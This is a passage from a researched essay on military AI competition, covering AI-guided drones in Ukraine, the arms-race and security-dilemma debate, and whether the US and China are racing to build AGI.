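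Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These are rough figures from people involved in the war, and the results depend on the weather, the pilot and the target. Such drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine ordered about 10,000 drones with AI, roughly half a percent of the nearly two million it acquired.

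Russia developed similar drones. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described one, the V2U, that could find and choose targets by itself using a commercial Nvidia computer. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but the Ukrainians had wreckage to examine. Russia also made heavy use of a method that needs no AI, connecting the drone to its pilot with a thin fibre-optic cable that can't be jammed.

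For Russia, the war in Ukraine gives a better date for fielded AI than any company's release. Both armies wanted drones that could steer themselves because of jamming, and machine vision made this possible. That technology comes from the same line of research that reduced errors in recognising photographs after 2012, not from chatbots. But the use of AI in the war didn't begin on a single day. Software for analysing information was in use in 2022, while drones that could finish an attack without their pilots spread gradually over the next three years.

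This was not the first military use of modern AI, since American forces had been using Project Maven's software in the Middle East since 2017. The war also provides little evidence about when China fielded any AI systems. The PLA has had no comparable chance to use its systems in combat, and its public requests from 2023 and 2024 were still mostly for small trials.

Chinese engineers had linked jamming to AI long before the 2022 invasion. Wood describes a 2016 article in which three researchers at a state-owned missile company wrote that Russian jamming of Ukrainian satellite navigation had pushed the United States to make its own weapons more intelligent. They were referring to the fighting that began in 2014, the year of Hagel's speech.

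## Is it an arms race, and does calling it one help to cause it?

Pentagon officials have disagreed about whether the United States is in an AI arms race. In 2018 Michael Griffin, an under secretary of defense, said there might be one but "we're not yet in it". Two years later Will Roper, who was in charge of buying equipment for the Air Force, wrote of a "digital arms race with China". Both men wanted the country to do more.

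Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes them both and sets out the fullest case against the phrase. Neither Scharre, then director of studies at CNAS, nor other critics of the phrase deny that armed forces are competing over AI. Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), for example, describes military competition between the United States, China and Russia as clear. The dispute is about whether this competition is an arms race, and whether calling it one makes it worse.

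### Is AI a weapon?

Scharre begins with a point from Heather Roff, who wrote in 2019 that the arms race label "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". AI is a general-purpose technology used by both armies and civilians, like electricity or the combustion engine, rather than a weapon like a missile or a tank. Countries may well be racing to adopt it, but Scharre expects the larger benefits to come outside the armed forces. In the nineteenth century, military power followed from economic gains. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7% in Russia.

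Roff is right that AI is a general-purpose technology, but that doesn't rule out an arms race. The steam engine was one too, and Britain and France still competed to build steam battleships in the 1850s. A drone with target-recognition software is a weapon, even if AI has many other uses. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) also compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, yet it predicts many AI arms races as various countries develop their own algorithms. Roff's point is a good reason not to count a civilian programme such as China's 2017 AI plan as an arms build-up, but a much weaker reason not to count AI-guided drones.

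CEPA, a Washington think tank, adds that the leading AI companies are not building weapons. That claim became harder to defend in 2025, when the Pentagon signed contracts with four of them.

### Is the spending too small?

Scharre's other main argument is that military spending on AI is too small to amount to an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two comparable rivals to be raising their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation normal, but in an arms race it would exceed 10% and might reach 25%. Scharre put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. Doubling that amount in a year would have raised the Pentagon's total spending by only about 0.7%.

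In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at about 1% and called the rivalry an "adoption competition". He thought the advantage would go to the armed forces whose culture best allowed them to use the technology.

The Pentagon's latest requests exceed the 0.7% figure, at least if drones count as AI. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, about 1.3% of its budget. Its 2027 request covered a broader category and came to $53.6 billion, about 3.6% of a much larger budget.

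These sums still don't meet Wallace's test. The total request for 2027 was 42% higher than the previous year's budget, but the extra $40 billion for drones and autonomy accounts for less than a tenth of that increase. Some of that $40 billion was also existing spending under a new heading. Wallace's definition also requires abnormal growth on both sides, and China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Its real spending is probably higher than the official figure, but no public evidence shows that AI is driving it up. Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds under Wallace's definition, although the number he based it on is out of date.

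A share of the budget may not be the right thing to measure. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of what the United States spent on the Second World War. A historian who looked only at total military spending would have missed it. Wallace designed his test to find out whether general build-ups lead to war, not to detect a contest over one technology.

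### The security dilemma

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is a better description. In a security dilemma, as the political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Suppose a government buys missiles purely to defend itself. Its neighbour can't be sure of this and has to plan for what the missiles could do, so it arms too. The first government then takes the neighbour's response as proof that it was right to worry.

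Charles Glaser pointed out that it isn't obviously wrong for a state to make a rival less secure, since this may deter an attack. It does harm if the rival's response leaves the first state no safer than before, or less safe.

A security dilemma can develop without a large budget, and with AI it might take very little money. In May 2016 Robert Work asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, even if the decisions are bad. An army that waits for a human to approve each shot could lose to one that doesn't, so both sides might give their machines more freedom, although each would prefer to keep people in charge. This could cost no more than changing the software on weapons they already own.

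Scharre compares this with financial markets, where firms began using programs that trade in milliseconds. Automated trading contributed to "flash crashes", or sudden plunges in prices, and regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too quickly. No regulator can halt a war in the same way. Scharre is closer to his opponents than his title suggests, because he accepts that this would be an arms race in the biologists' sense, like the one in which predators and prey both evolve to run faster and neither gains.

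The best evidence for this kind of rivalry is in the two sides' documents. In a December 2015 speech, Work cited Chinese and Russian investment in robotics, and 45 days later an article in *PLA Daily* took up the idea of an AI revolution in war. Each side also created or planned new bodies and programmes with the other in mind. Project Maven's founding memo refers to capable adversaries, and the Pentagon presented its Replicator drones as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. James Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare* (2019), mentions a Chinese counterpart to DARPA. He thought AI had few strategic effects by itself and mattered mainly because it improved things such as missiles and cyberattacks, but that it was becoming a major potential source of competition between great powers.

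The security dilemma fits only partly, however, because it assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe. The Third Offset was meant to let American ships and aircraft keep operating close to China in a war, and Chinese officers who objected to that understood it correctly. A Hoover Institution essay says that mistrust and misperception have made the American-Chinese dilemma worse. Governments can reduce both by explaining themselves better, but that won't resolve a conflict over who should control the waters around Taiwan.

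Much of the disagreement between the two camps disappears once questions of fact are separated from questions of wording.

| Claim | Do the two camps disagree? | What the disagreement is about |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces are competing over AI | No | |
| AI is a general-purpose technology | No | Wording: whether software can count as "arms" |
| An arms race requires abnormal growth in total spending | Yes | Wording: Wallace's definition requires it, Colin Gray's does not |
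| Military AI spending is still small | Partly | Both: what to count, and what China and secret programmes spend |
| Each side is reacting to the other's AI, and not just to its missiles and ships | Partly | Fact: internal plans could show it |
| Talk of a race makes the competition worse | Yes | Fact: hardly anyone has tested it |

### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to distinguish the dangers of race talk from those of an actual race. The dangers they discuss include cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

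The argument that talk can create a race is a version of what the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to make it true. If enough customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing and take out their money, the bank fails. In the AI version, officials hear that a rival is racing, raise their estimate of what it is doing, and spend more or drop safety rules. The rival sees this and does the same, which creates a race.

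The law professors Arbel and Tokson make this argument about current American policy in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They say the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose later work is described in Transformer, calls the story of a race for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction" that could come true for the same reason.

Richardson's equations show how a false belief could have this effect. In the original example, two countries each spend 10 a year and have no reason to change. If each believes that the other spends 20% more than it does, each reacts to an imagined 12 instead of the real 10, and its spending starts to rise, at first by 0.6 a year (3.6 − 4 + 1). In less than four years, both really are spending 12. If they keep overestimating by the same proportion, their spending levels off at 25. If they overestimate by more than a third, it never levels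 off.

Those numbers are invented, and good intelligence could correct the mistake before it did much harm. But as in this example, a build-up can start just because two governments are wrong about each other, even if neither has become more hostile.

The argument that talk of an arms race helps cause one doesn't fit the start of military competition well. By July 2017, when, according to Transformer, Americans began to fear losing an AI race, the Pentagon already had the Third Offset and Project Maven. Some people had talked of an arms race earlier, including the AI and robotics researchers who wrote in a 2015 open letter that a global one would be "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. But they wanted to prevent a race, and there is no sign that Pentagon planners took the idea from them. Talk of a race could still have sped up the competition once it had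 begun.

To confirm that talk of an arms race helped cause one, a historian would need a case in which the talk changed, the rival's known abilities did not, and spending then rose. Useful evidence would include two intelligence estimates of the same foreign programme, one from before the talk changed and one from after, and Chinese budget papers that cited American speeches as a reason for spending more.

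DARPA's campaign of the early 1980s is the closest precedent. Its warnings about Japan, which its own managers privately doubted, helped it raise money. This confirms the first half of the argument, that talk of a race attracts funding. But nothing suggests that Japan expanded its own programme in response, so the talk did not produce a race.

The recent evidence is weaker. Transformer reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, so officials don't believe every claim they hear about a race. Transformer also quotes a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, soon after the White House published its AI Action Plan. The participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance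 had made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is the kind of reaction the argument predicts, but it is a single secondhand remark.

One objection is that rivals respond to each other's capabilities, whatever anyone calls the competition. Chinese officers studied the technologies in the Third Offset, and the Pentagon's budget chief justified the 2027 drone request by citing the use of drones on the battlefield. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition, because those wars show which weapons work and spread them to other countries. They consider arms race dynamics already observable. If capabilities explain nearly everything, then following Scharre's advice that governments should avoid talking about an "AI arms race" would have little effect beyond news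 coverage.

The objection is weaker for AI because software capabilities are hard to see, so governments have to rely more on what their rivals say than they did with battleships. Work evidently thought words mattered, since he wanted the Pentagon to reveal some of its technology to deter rivals. Talk of a race probably has the most effect just after an impressive demonstration, when officials don't yet know what to make of what they have seen.

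Armed forces can also cut corners without any race. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers were behind schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign rival was involved.

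Believing in a race adds to such pressure. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, as saying that military AI will be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfectly aligned AI doesn't reliably do what people intend, so Hegseth is using the race as a reason to accept less safe AI. This isn't evidence that the Pentagon has fielded an unsafe system as a result.

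### Is anyone racing to artificial general intelligence?

Much of the recent argument is about a race to build AGI, which most experts think does not exist yet. That race is different from military competition over things like drones and command software, which armies can use now. A country could compete hard in one without pursuing the other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a state as part of the AGI race only if its main aim in developing advanced AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. They think a race must also have a finish, which is why nobody speaks of a race for GDP. In the AGI race, the finish would be a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that the winner could dominate every other country.

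In July 2025 they argued that no such race was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many of the best models were free to download. A state that expected the winner to dominate the world would probably not allow this.

The point about government investment is weak for the United States, because American companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars and the state didn't need to. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect of a racing state, Washington has also avoided slowing its own developers and tried to slow its rival's, but not consistently for the sake of AGI. Some of Biden's senior officials feared that China would reach AGI first. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the belief that AGI was close as a harmful distraction,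 according to Transformer. The administration has also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which a government determined to reach AGI first would be unlikely to do, since the chips could help China build it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also cites the chip sales and concludes that it is "far from clear" that the two countries are racing. It warns of three dangers if a race begins.

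- The other side might win.
- It could lead to war. A government that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, or let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. The authors think disbelief offers some protection here, since leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it.
- People could lose control of the AI itself, because developers in a hurry would have less time to make it safe. The first two dangers are familiar from older arms races, but this one is new.

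Other critics doubt that there is anything to win. Arbel and Tokson argue that there is no finish line because knowledge about AI spreads too quickly. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson allow that an AI able to improve itself might give its owner a lasting lead, though they doubt it. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either.

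These are good reasons not to race, but they don't show that nobody will. Nor do they count against a military arms race, since the naval race between Britain and Germany had no finish line. A state can also race because it wrongly believes that a rival is racing. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and learned only in late 1944 that the Germans were nowhere near it. By then the American project was almost finished, and the race that followed was with the Soviet Union. Rendall and his colleagues have a similar worry about AGI, that China may not be racing now but might feel it has to if it comes to believe that the United States is.

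The public evidence suggests that China's leaders are not racing to build AGI. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke report that most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close. The leadership has not made AGI a national priority and wants AI mainly for economic growth. According to Transformer, Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies.

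These works are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, the article in The Wire China and the study that Transformer's article is based on. The two papers by philosophers share two authors, and both cite him on China. All of these works rely on China's public statements and actions. A secret programme is possible, though it would need huge numbers of advanced chips, which China has struggled to buy.

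So far, American talk of an AGI race does not seem to have provoked China into racing. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Sixteen months later, China's new Five-Year Plan said only that the country would "explore development paths" for general AI.
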